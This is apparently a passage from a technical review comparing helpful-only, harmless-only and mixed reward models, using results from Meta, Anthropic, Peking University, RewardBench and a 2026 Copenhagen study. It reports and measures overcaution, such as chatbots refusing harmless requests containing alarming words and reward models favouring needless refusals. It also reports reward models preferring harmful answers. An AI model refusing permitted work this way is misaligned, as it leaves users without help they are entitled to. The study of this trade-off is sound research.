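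On another prompt, both reward models scored the same response higher. The user asked the chatbot to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. A version trained with a quarter of the safety data happily accepted, and scored 0.74 for safety and 0.91 for helpfulness. The version trained with all of the safety data declined and lectured the user about respecting other people's tastes, and scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness.

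### Whether tension justified two models

Touvron and colleagues suggest that tension between helpfulness and safety may explain why each model did best on its own kind of comparison. This tension might confuse a single model trained on both, which would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better response. They concluded that training two models made the task easier.

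The accuracies are weak evidence for this conclusion. Reward models trained on different data will usually each do best on the data most like their own, whether or not the labels conflict. A model trained on cooking questions and one trained on legal questions would show the same pattern. Meta would have needed a third model, trained in full on both kinds of data, to find out whether combining them lowers accuracy, and the published results don't include one.

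The Helpfulness model is the closest substitute for a mixed model, since its training mixture included a good deal of safety data. It was more accurate than the Safety model on four of the six tests that Meta reports, and only slightly less accurate on Meta's safety comparisons. That small difference may be due as much to the Safety model's extra loss term for telling safe from unsafe responses as to training the models separately. Without the term, the Safety model reached 63.7% on the safety comparisons, 0.9 points above the Helpfulness model. A developer could add a similar term to a mixed model.

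An experiment with chatbots suggests the same thing. Holding the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 samples, Meta tuned six versions of Llama 2 with between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score rose, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant, which Meta attributed to already having enough helpfulness data. However, with more safety data, the chatbot more often refused less common, harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Even with all of the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. Meta's own reward models did the scoring, so any shared bias toward cautious answers would have hidden some of the loss in helpfulness.

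There is a better argument for two models, and it doesn't depend on their accuracy. A single score can't show whether a response did badly because it was dangerous or because it was useless. With two scores, a developer can decide which one matters for a given prompt. During reinforcement learning, Meta combined them by a simple rule:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the chatbot's reward came from the Safety model.
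- Otherwise it came from the Helpfulness model.

The Ponzi explanation, with a safety score of 0.21, would pass the threshold. Its reward would be based on its helpfulness score of 0.98 if the prompt were untagged, and on its safety score if the prompt were tagged. The tags thus sorted the prompts, which Bai and colleagues thought a mixed model might learn to do internally. Because of the tags, the Safety model also seldom had to rank responses to ordinary questions, so its poor accuracy on helpfulness comparisons mattered less.

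Meta chose the 0.15 threshold using its safety test set, where 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe. The threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. At a threshold of 0.5, the extra term in the Safety model's loss raised the share of unsafe responses caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, but it improved pairwise accuracy by less than a point.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) makes a stronger case for separation, calling a single mixed training objective unreliable because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. It collects the two kinds of judgment separately and adjusts their relative weight as the chatbot trains. Adjusting the weight handled the conflict better than keeping it fixed, but this comparison doesn't test whether one reward model could have learned both kinds of judgment.

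### Separate and joint reward models in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories still use both separate and joint reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta kept separate helpfulness and safety models, weighted them 0.7 and 0.3, and found it important to give each model prompts like those it had trained on. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used only one of the two for any given prompt. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores helpfulness and safety separately, then combines the scores so that a truly unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one reward model on both human preferences and synthetic safety data; it writes out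 the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same approach, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a single public reward model to score responses to the prompts from Anthropic's dataset.

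## Helpfulness-only models from other projects on harmlessness tests

Meta trained each of its two reward models on some comparisons of the other kind, so their scores don't measure the effect of leaving one kind out entirely. A few models from other projects come closer to training on helpfulness alone. Their developers built them for other purposes, and their harmlessness scores appear in tables about something else. Two of them, SteamSHP-XL and the Beaver reward model, scored well below chance on harmlessness comparisons.

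### SteamSHP-XL, trained on Reddit votes and Anthropic's helpfulness data

Meta compared its Llama 2 reward models with two public baselines, one of which was SteamSHP-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from a Stanford group. SteamSHP-XL ranked 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly but only 34.2% of the harmlessness pairs. On Meta's comparisons, it got 52.8% for helpfulness and 43.8% for safety.

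According to its model card, *SteamSHP-XL* was trained on preferences from 18 Reddit communities and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. Stanford NLP's smaller version, *SteamSHP-Large*, has 780 million parameters and was also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Neither model card lists harmlessness comparisons, so both count as helpful-only models. Reddit users sometimes vote down cruel or dangerous answers, but the models evidently learned little about Anthropic's harmlessness labels from those votes.

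*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, reports that the same model got 63.3% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 38.4% on the harmlessness pairs. The small differences from Meta's figures may come from how each team used the model. SteamSHP normally reads both responses together and outputs the letter A or B, whereas Meta describes all its baselines as able to score one response alone. SteamSHP-Large got 62.9% on helpfulness and 37.9% on harmlessness. Anthropic's harmlessness test set has more than 2,000 pairs, so luck can't explain any of these results.

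SteamSHP-XL's 43.8% on Meta's safety comparisons may look milder than it is, because only 18% of those pairs set a safe response against an unsafe one. If the model did as well on the other 82% as it did on Meta's helpfulness test (52.8%), it got only about 3% of the safe-against-unsafe pairs right. The true figure is probably higher, since the model may also have favoured the worse response when both were unsafe.

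### Two versions of the Open Assistant model

Meta's other baseline was a reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. The model got 67.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 68.4% on the harmlessness pairs, which would be a striking exception to the pattern if it were a helpfulness-only model.

The Open Assistant model that Meta tested probably wasn't trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Open Assistant published two versions, and Meta didn't specify which it used. The card for the earlier version, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers to questions, and a synthetic set of instructions and responses. For the later version, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), the developers added Anthropic's dataset, with no sign that they left out the harmlessness part.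 The model's scores on Anthropic's two test sets were nearly equal, in the high sixties, which is about what one would expect if it had trained on both kinds of comparisons.

Lambert and colleagues tested the later version by name, and their numbers only partly agree with Meta's.

| Model | Tested by | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | Meta | 66.8% | 34.2% |
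| SteamSHP-XL | RewardBench | 63.3% | 38.4% |
| SteamSHP-Large | RewardBench | 62.9% | 37.9% |
| Open Assistant, version not stated | Meta | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Open Assistant, version 2 | RewardBench | 70.9% | 56.4% |

The 12-point gap on harmlessness is hard to explain, and some of the model's other results on the benchmark are odd. It got 0.6% on pairs of C++ programs and 100% on pairs of Python programs, although the correct and faulty programs often differ by only a token or two. A technical problem, such as how the code handled long inputs or tied scores, seems more likely than a real difference in skill, so neither harmlessness figure is good evidence about helpful-only models.

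### Anthropic's helpful-only model and 500 agreed comparisons

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested whether a reward model could learn to avoid harm from a few written principles instead of human harmlessness labels. For comparison, they included a helpful-only model and a mixed model, each with 175 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the largest model in the 2022 experiment. They also used cleaner test labels.

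The test had 500 harmlessness comparisons, and for each one, four crowdworkers had independently agreed on which response was less harmful. Two people often disagree on ordinary comparisons, so requiring agreement removes much of the noise and makes a wrong answer more likely to be the model's mistake. Random guessing on 500 pairs would usually score between about 46% and 54%.

The principle-based models learned from labels that another language model had produced. For the first, the team chose five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, and had a language model write questions that probed for them. A partly trained helpful chatbot wrote two responses to each question. A separate language model then used a principle about the trait to choose the better response. These comparisons trained what the paper calls a trait preference model. The general "good for humanity"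 model was trained the same way, but with 97,706 questions on a wider range of traits and nine principles about what is best for people.

The general model did best on the 500 comparisons, ahead of even the mixed model. The trait model was clearly worse than the mixed model, and the helpful-only model was worse still. Kundu and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating them in the text, so the order is clear but not whether the helpful-only model fell below 50%. The result indicates that scaling to 175 billion parameters had not made up for the missing harmlessness data.

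The general model's success also suggests that unfamiliar prompts alone don't explain low accuracy. Its training questions asked about an AI's own motives and behaviour, and Kundu and colleagues describe red-team prompts as outside its training distribution. It still beat a mixed model that had trained on harmlessness comparisons. A model can do well on a new kind of prompt if what it learned elsewhere still applies. For example, a model trained to prefer the response that is better for people can judge replies to a request for a cruel taunt correctly, whereas one trained to prefer the response that does what the user asked would favour the taunt.

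However, training on harm-related principles did not always help. Larger trait models were better at identifying the five traits but less accurate on the harmlessness comparisons. Some of the general model's success may also come from the language model that labelled its data, since the labels could reflect whatever that model had already learned about harm.

The same paper has some evidence about transfer from harmlessness to helpfulness, though it comes from chatbots trained with reward models. A chatbot rewarded only by the general model's scores became evasive after about 250 training steps, and crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. Another chatbot, whose reward model had also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons, became more helpful and stayed nearly as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual harmlessness principles. The reward model with no helpfulness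 data evidently didn't penalise useless answers enough, much like the harmless-only models of 2022.

### The Beaver models and comparisons labelled twice

The Beaver models come from the Safe RLHF project at Peking University. One is a reward model that scores helpfulness and the other is a cost model that scores harm, each with 7 billion parameters. Unlike with the other models, annotators labelled the same prompts and responses twice, once for which response was more helpful and once for which was less harmful.

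If the prompt asks for a taunt about losing at chess, an annotator might mark the taunt as more helpful and a friendly suggestion as less harmful. The same pair then enters both training sets with opposite labels. If the prompt is a question about a basil plant, the annotator would mark watering advice as more helpful, but the harm label would depend on some minor difference, since neither response is dangerous.

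This removes the main weakness of Anthropic's design, in which red-team conversations fell outside the helpful-only models' training data. The Beaver reward model was trained on responses to harmful requests, with judgments of which response was more helpful. If it scores the harmful response higher, a lack of training on harmful requests is a much weaker explanation.

Lambert and colleagues tested both models on Anthropic's comparisons:

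| Model | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver reward model | 57.2% | 38.0% |
| Beaver cost model | 54.6% | 67.8% |

The reward model's 38.0% is almost the same as SteamSHP-XL's 38.4%, even though the two models learned from different data. The reward model scored below chance despite having seen harmful requests. It also wasn't very good at judging helpfulness in Anthropic's conversations, so its preference for the more harmful response was stronger than its preference for the more helpful one.

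The comparison is limited, partly because Peking University's annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, while Anthropic told its helpfulness workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Separate judgments are more likely to conflict, because an annotator can reward a fluent answer to a dangerous request without endorsing it. Shared prompts also remove prompt differences as a confound in training but not in testing. Lambert and colleagues built support for the Safe RLHF comparisons into their software but left the results out of their analysis. Scoring held-out pairs from that data against both sets of labels would have been a more direct test.

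### An extra label for the cost model

The two Beaver models did not receive quite the same training. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and only the cost model learned from those labels. Its loss for a pair has the form

loss = log(1 + e^−(C_worse − C_better)) + log(1 + e^−(s_worse × C_worse)) + log(1 + e^−(s_better × C_better))

Here C is the cost of a response, "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in order, as in an ordinary reward model. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. If the taunt has a cost of 0.5 and the friendly suggestion 0.2, the order is right, but training will keep pushing the suggestion's cost down because the suggestion is safe and its cost is still above zero.

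The extra labels make the cost model's results harder to interpret than the reward model's low score on harmlessness, because the reward model had no such labels. The cost model's 54.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs is clearly above chance, since there are 6,192 of them, whereas Anthropic's harmless-only models fell below chance on such pairs. The shared prompts, the extra labels or better responses in the training data could explain the difference. A second cost model trained without the last two terms would help separate these explanations.

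### Refusals of dangerous and harmless requests

RewardBench also has a safety section, with 740 pairs in five groups. In four groups, the right choice is a refusal or another harmless reply, and the wrong one is a harmful answer. For the dangerous and offensive requests, Lambert and colleagues took the refusals from GPT-3.5 and the harmful answers from a model with its safety training removed, and checked those answers by hand. In the fifth group, the prompts contain alarming words but are harmless, so the right choice is to answer and the wrong one is to refuse. An invented example is a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

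| Group | Pairs | SteamSHP-XL | Beaver reward | Beaver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests: refuse | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 99.0% |
| Offensive requests: refuse | 100 | 3.0% | 28.0% | 100.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts: refuse | 154 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 99.4% |
| Do Not Answer: give the harmless reply | 136 | 16.9% | 19.1% | 76.5% |
| XSTest, safe prompts: answer | 250 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 35.2% |

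The paper lists average safety scores of 29.4% for the Beaver reward model and 81.8% for the cost model, but weighting every pair equally, as it describes, would give about 38% and 74%. The scores for the separate groups are more informative than either average.

Across the first four groups, SteamSHP-XL preferred the harmful answer in about 88% of pairs. On the safe prompts, it preferred the answer to the refusal 88% of the time. The corresponding rates for the Beaver reward model were about 83% and 79%. Both models come close to a rule that rewards doing what the user asked, whatever the request.

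The cost model had the opposite bias but was less indiscriminate. It preferred the harmless reply in about 93% of pairs in the first four groups, and a needless refusal in 65% of the pairs with safe prompts. Some of its success probably comes from its extra labels, which trained it to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, because most of these pairs contain one plainly safe response and one plainly unsafe one.

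These pairs are much easier to interpret than Anthropic's, where the "less harmful" response is often nonsense or still harmful. A helpful-only model can score near zero when every pair sets a refusal against a full answer to a dangerous request, because a model that consistently prefers full answers gets nearly every pair wrong.

### A preference for longer answers

A preference for longer responses, rather than for harmful ones, could also explain the low scores. Refusals tend to be short, so a model with this preference would favour a detailed harmful answer over a brief refusal, and a detailed proper answer over a needless refusal. Both SteamSHP-XL and the Beaver reward model show this pattern.

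Results elsewhere in the benchmark suggest that response length affects these models' scores. Two groups of ordinary chat comparisons each pair a strong model's responses with a much weaker model's, with a similar gap in quality. In one group, Lambert and colleagues chose models whose responses have nearly the same average length. The Beaver reward model got 100% on the other group but only 63.2% on the length-matched one. SteamSHP-XL went from 98.9% to 69.5%. ArmoRM, the best reward model in the paper, got 94.7% and 96.8%, so the length-matched pairs are not harder in themselves.

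The Beaver reward model also did badly on tests unrelated to safety. It scored 28.7% on the benchmark's hard chat questions, many of which pair a correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. It scored 8.7% on mathematics problems, where it had to choose between a correct reference solution and a wrong one written by a model. A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can't explain a preference for wrong solutions. The surface features that led the model to rate those solutions higher may also have led it to rate harmful answers higher.

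A preference for short responses can't explain the cost model's results in the same way. The model scored 46.5% on the mathematics problems, close to chance, and 99% or more on three of the groups that call for a refusal.

### Good judges of refusals near chance on Anthropic's pairs

Some models that recognise dangerous answers well still do poorly on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the highest-scoring reward models in the paper, rated the refusal higher for 97.4% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and the answer higher for 89.2% of the safe ones, but its accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs was 48.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Lambert and colleagues asked to choose between responses, got 96.8% and 95.2% on the same XSTest groups and 52.5% on Anthropic's pairs.

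A score near 50% on Anthropic's harmlessness set is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise harm. The labels contain a pattern that models can learn, since Meta's Safety model did well on them after training on comparisons from the same dataset. But that pattern differs from the broader judgments that let GPT-4o tell a proper refusal from a dangerous answer. SteamSHP-XL and the Beaver reward model score about 14 points below GPT-4o on this set and 78 points below it on the dangerous requests.

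Several other models in the paper score well on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but poorly on the harmlessness pairs. RM-Gemma-7B got 71.2% on helpfulness and 34.9% on harmlessness, and UltraRM-13B got 66.9% and 44.2%. Lambert and colleagues use UltraRM as an example of a model focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. They report that its developers trained it on Anthropic's dataset but don't say whether that included the harmlessness part, and they don't describe RM-Gemma's training data. Neither model can therefore be counted as helpfulness-only, even though their scores resemble SteamSHP-XL's.

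## Retraining on Anthropic's public data: the hidden-context study of 2023

SteamSHP-XL, the Beaver models and the others in RewardBench differ in size, data and training method, so their labels alone may not explain the gaps between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, removed most of those differences by training helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed reward models from the same base model on Anthropic's released data. The harmless-only model scored 49.5% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which is about chance, whereas Bai and colleagues had reported harmless-only models scoring well below chance.

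### One base model, and labels from GPT-3.5

The team trained all three models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones. Training took two passes through the data for the helpful-only and harmless-only models and one pass through the larger dataset for the mixed model, so all three had roughly the same number of training steps.

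Siththaranjan and colleagues first used Anthropic's original labels. They found that models trained on both kinds of comparison could distinguish them by the prompt, and scored responses to red-team prompts for harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had tentatively proposed that models do this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues give no figures for it.

The study's researchers wanted a model that could not tell from the prompt which quality a pair had been labeled for, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset for the other quality. Some pairs of answers to ordinary questions were now labeled for which was less harmful, and some pairs of responses to red-team prompts for which was more helpful. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original workers 63% of the time on a sample where both judged the same quality, about as often as Anthropic's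 researchers had agreed with the company's workers.

The paper's description implies that the helpful-only and harmless-only models also trained on this relabelled data. If so, each trained on both kinds of prompt, as the Beaver models did, and each differs from Anthropic's model of the same name. Anthropic released far more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, so if the team relabelled half of each set, about three quarters of the harmless-only model's labels came from GPT-3.5 judging answers to ordinary questions, and about three quarters of the helpful-only model's labels came from people. GPT-3.5's instructions also listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses as an example of harm, so some of its harmlessness labels may have rewarded helpfulness.

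### Chance level on helpfulness comparisons

The helpfulness test used Anthropic's held-out comparisons with their original human labels. The other test used pairs of one safe and one harmful response.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | Pairs in which the harmful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmless-only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Mixed | 68.2% | 25.1% |

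The helpful-only model's 72.6% accuracy is normal for these noisy labels. The harmless-only model's 49.5% is indistinguishable from guessing. On a test of about 6,200 pairs, the size of the public helpfulness test set, guessing would usually score between 48.8% and 51.2%. The harmless-only model had therefore not learned to favor either the answers people found more helpful or the ones they found less helpful.

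The mixed model was 4.4 points less accurate than the helpful-only model. Some of that difference may arise because the mixed model was trained on each helpfulness label once instead of twice, so 4.4 points is an upper estimate of the accuracy lost to conflicting labels.

### 187 pairs of safe and harmful responses

The study doesn't report how the helpful-only model did on Anthropic's held-out harmlessness comparisons. To test that model on harmlessness, the team used adversarial prompts from an earlier study by Alexander Wei and colleagues, which had recorded the responses of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They kept the prompts to which one chatbot had responded safely and the other harmfully, leaving 187 pairs of responses.

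The helpful-only model scored the harmful response higher in 98 of these 187 pairs, the harmless-only model in 7 and the mixed model in 47, giving accuracies of 47.6%, 96.3% and 74.9% respectively. Guessing would usually score between about 43% and 57%, so the helpful-only model's result is also consistent with chance.

These accuracies are not comparable with those on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Unlike many of Anthropic's pairs, every pair here has one clearly safe response and one clearly harmful one. The responses also came from much better chatbots than the ones Anthropic's workers had talked to. The better chatbots' refusals, like Llama 2's, may have been informative enough for a helpful-only model to score fairly well.

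The two responses in each pair came from different chatbots, so a reward model that scored one chatbot's style higher would gain or lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to harm. Another complication is that the selection dropped every prompt on which both chatbots gave safe responses or both gave harmful ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the helpful-only model's errors to harmful responses generally being more helpful than refusals. That may be true of many pairs, but this model preferred the harmful response only about half the time, whereas SteamSHP-XL preferred it nearly every time on RewardBench's dangerous requests.

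### A label without its question

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeller's identity is one example, since two people may want different things from the same answer. In the mixed model's data, the hidden context is the question the labeller was answering. The training data record that the friendly suggestion beat the chess taunt in one comparison and lost to it in another, but not that the labeller was judging harm in the first and helpfulness in the second.

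A model that gives each response a single score must somehow combine the two sets of labels. The team proved that standard training does this by Borda count, named after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they beat. For n possible responses, the Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of labels that prefer a to b, and a response compared with itself counts as ½. It is the average probability that people prefer the response to another one. The theorem states that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, response a gets a higher score than response b exactly when its Borda count is higher.

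This is because, ignoring a small penalty on large scores, the training loss is lowest when each response's predicted chances of beating each of its rivals add up to the same total as its actual shares of wins in the labels. A higher score means a higher predicted total, so the responses with the highest scores are the ones that win most often on average.

Suppose the request for a chess taunt has three possible responses: the taunt, the friendly suggestion and a line of nonsense. Half the labels are about helpfulness and rank the responses in that order. The other half are about harmlessness and rank the friendly suggestion first, the nonsense second and the taunt last. The taunt beats each of the others in half the labels, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50. The friendly suggestion beats the taunt in half the labels and the nonsense in all of them, so its count is (0.5 +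 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and the model gives it the highest score.

A cruder taunt could replace the nonsense. It would be less helpful than the original taunt but more helpful than the friendly suggestion, and it would be the most harmful of the three. The original taunt would then beat the cruder one on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the friendly suggestion would beat the cruder one only on harmlessness.

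| Response | Borda count with nonsense as the third response | Borda count with a cruder taunt as the third response |
|---|---|---|
| Original taunt | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Friendly suggestion | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Third response | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The labels comparing the original taunt with the friendly suggestion are evenly split in both cases, but the ranking flips because the third response changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlimited data doesn't remove this dependence. In one example, with two groups of people who want different things, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The paper mainly studies a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, but notes that similar results hold for reward models.

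Borda count also ignores how much worse one response is than another. Replacing the taunt with instructions for seriously hurting the roommate would not change any number in the table, as long as the labels ranked the responses in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone.

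The theorem describes an idealised version of what happened to the mixed model. Anthropic's dataset usually has one pair of responses per prompt, so the model has to generalise from similar conversations, and nothing guarantees that it does so by Borda count. The team checked the theorem directly only in a small artificial experiment, where the learned scores closely matched the Borda counts.

The mixed model may have lost so little accuracy on helpfulness because the harmlessness labels weakened the preference for helpful answers without reversing it. Suppose the basil watering advice wins 75% of helpfulness comparisons and half of harmlessness comparisons, since neither answer is dangerous. In an equal mixture, it still wins 62.5% of the time. The harmless-only model's 49.5% accuracy suggests that harmlessness labels were about this uninformative on ordinary prompts. On the adversarial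 pairs, the harmlessness labels strongly favoured the safe response, and mixing in helpfulness labels reduced accuracy much more, to 21 points below the harmless-only model's.

### Measuring hidden context with r-squared

The team also trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

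P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If labels about the taunt keep disagreeing, the model can fit them by giving the taunt a large σ.

From these outputs, the team calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the prompt and response accounts for:

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

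If the average scores have a variance of 4 and the average σ² is 1, then r² is 0.8, and the study attributes the remaining 0.2 to hidden context. The study found an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. A second method, which spreads probability over ten fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Both methods gave the lowest value for the combined labels. The values differ a lot between methods, so only comparisons within a method are very informative.

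When the team combined the labels, accuracy on the helpfulness test fell by only 4.4 points, but the drop in r² indicates that the two sets disagreed more than this small loss suggests. A model can still rank most helpfulness pairs correctly while becoming much less certain what score each response should get.

However, the drop could occur even if the two sets of labels were not opposed. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness scores vary equally, each makes up half of the data, and there is no other noise. Then r² equals (1 + c) / 2, where c is the correlation between the two scores. This gives 1 if the scores agree perfectly, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are perfectly opposed. The measured 0.53 is close to the value for unrelated scores. But each set of labels also has its own noise. Dividing 0.53 by 0.83, the average of the two separate r² values, allows for this noise and gives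 about 0.64, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

This estimate is rough, partly because r² also counts differences in average score between prompts, which comparisons don't determine. In an average over all prompts, agreement on ordinary prompts could also mask strong opposition on red-team ones.

The spread of scores helped identify some harmful responses. With average scores, the ten-score model ranked the harmful response higher in 32.1% of the adversarial pairs. With a pessimistic score, taken from near the bottom of each response's range, this fell to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. For the mean-and-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but helpfulness accuracy dropped by 2 points. Responses that people would rate very differently on helpfulness and harmlessness tend to have wide ranges, so a pessimistic score penalises them even though the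 model isn't told which labels were about harm.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reprints the accuracies of the three original models, so its table is not an independent replication. The paper adds a method that learns a set of reward functions, each satisfying a different combination of labels. Averaging over the set lowered the rate of preferring harmful responses to 17.6%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%.

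### The same question on the other kind of prompt

The relabelled data also made it possible to test whether a reward model that has learned to judge helpfulness on ordinary prompts can judge it on red-team prompts. Because the criterion is the same for both sets of prompts, a poor result can't come from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ran this test by training small networks on the internal representations of Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model whose weights they left unchanged. Each network also received the label's criterion, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Across six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, they varied how often the criterion matched the type of prompt, from 50% to 100%. At 100%, every ordinary prompt has a helpfulness label and every red-team prompt has a harmlessness label,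 as in Anthropic's original data.

With that arrangement, the networks were 64.1% to 68.4% accurate on new pairs where the question matched the prompt, but only 53.5% to 54.9% accurate where it didn't. GPT-3.5 produced the mismatched labels, which may be harder to predict. Networks trained on an even split still reached 60.0% to 63.7% on them, so most of the shortfall came from not having been trained on that question with that kind of prompt.

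The networks could have ignored the stated question during training, since the prompt already revealed it. A version with a separate output for each question was designed to make this harder, but it still scored only 53.8%. Adding mismatched examples helped gradually, and the three designs scored between 55.9% and 58.9% when these examples made up 10% of the training data. Training all of Llama-3-8B's weights might have produced better transfer. But what these networks learned about helpfulness from questions like the one about basil was of little use for judging which response to a red-team prompt was more helpful.

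## Fifty-four small reward models: the Copenhagen study of 2026

Both earlier studies that retrained models on Anthropic's public data used some labels from GPT-3.5. Tanwar and Atanasova, at the University of Copenhagen, used Anthropic's original labels in a study they posted in June 2026 and revised in October. They trained helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed reward models from the same base models and tested them on public benchmarks, where the better response is usually much clearer than in Anthropic's comparisons. On some of these tests, the models trained on one kind of comparison got nearly every pair wrong. The researchers then searched the models for neurons that might explain why helpfulness and harmlessness interfere.

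### Six base models and three benchmarks

Three of the base models are from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 family and have about 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. The other three are from Hugging Face's newer SmolLM2 family and have 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each base model on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons, and on both, using three random seeds for each, which makes 54 reward models. They updated all the weights instead of using a less compute-intensive method such as LoRA, because they wanted to study the neurons afterwards. This limited the size of the models they could train. Their largest is about a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest in 2022.

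The helpful-only and harmless-only models trained for two passes through their data and the mixed models for one. If the researchers used everything Anthropic released, then counting repeats, the helpful-only models trained on about 236,000 comparisons, the mixed models on 162,000 and the harmless-only models on 88,000. About 27% of the mixed models' data was harmlessness data.

Tanwar and Atanasova report each model's accuracy on Anthropic's held-out comparisons only for the kind of data it was trained on, so the study doesn't repeat Anthropic's own cross-dataset test. To test the models on the other kind, they took 25 groups of test items from three benchmarks and classed 17 as helpfulness tests and 8 as harmlessness tests.

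- RewardBench uses pairs, so chance level is 50%.
- *RewardBench 2* has one right response and three wrong ones in the five groups used here, so chance level is 25%.
- Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, prepared three versions of every right and wrong response: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. They compare each right version with each wrong version, giving nine pairs per prompt and a chance level of 50%.

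All three kinds of model averaged between 48% and 51% on RM-Bench's chat questions, about what guessing between two responses would produce. However, Tanwar and Atanasova describe RM-Bench as a test of picking the best of several responses, which would put chance accuracy below 50%.

### Refusals set against answers

These are the average accuracies on the eight harmlessness tests, over all six base models:

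| Test | Chance level | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests: refuse | 50% | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests: refuse | 50% | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts: refuse | 50% | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts: answer | 50% | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Do Not Answer: give the harmless reply | 50% | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
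| RM-Bench, unsafe prompts: refuse | 50% | 8.3% | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| RM-Bench, safe prompts: answer | 50% | 91.7% | 11.6% | 57.8% |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 25% | 11.1% | 69.7% | 33.4% |

The helpful-only models averaged 0.22% accuracy on dangerous requests, or four correct choices out of 1,800 (18 models on 100 pairs each). Size made no difference, since none of the six base models averaged more than 1%.

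Scores can be this extreme because nearly all of these items compare a refusal with an answer. For the safe XSTest prompts, Lambert and colleagues collected refusals from several chatbots, and used a stock one-line apology when none had refused. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues got refusals of harmless requests by telling GPT-4o to be over-cautious, and harmful answers to dangerous requests from a model with its safety training removed. Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one response that declines and three that comply, so a model that favours compliance will fail almost all of them.

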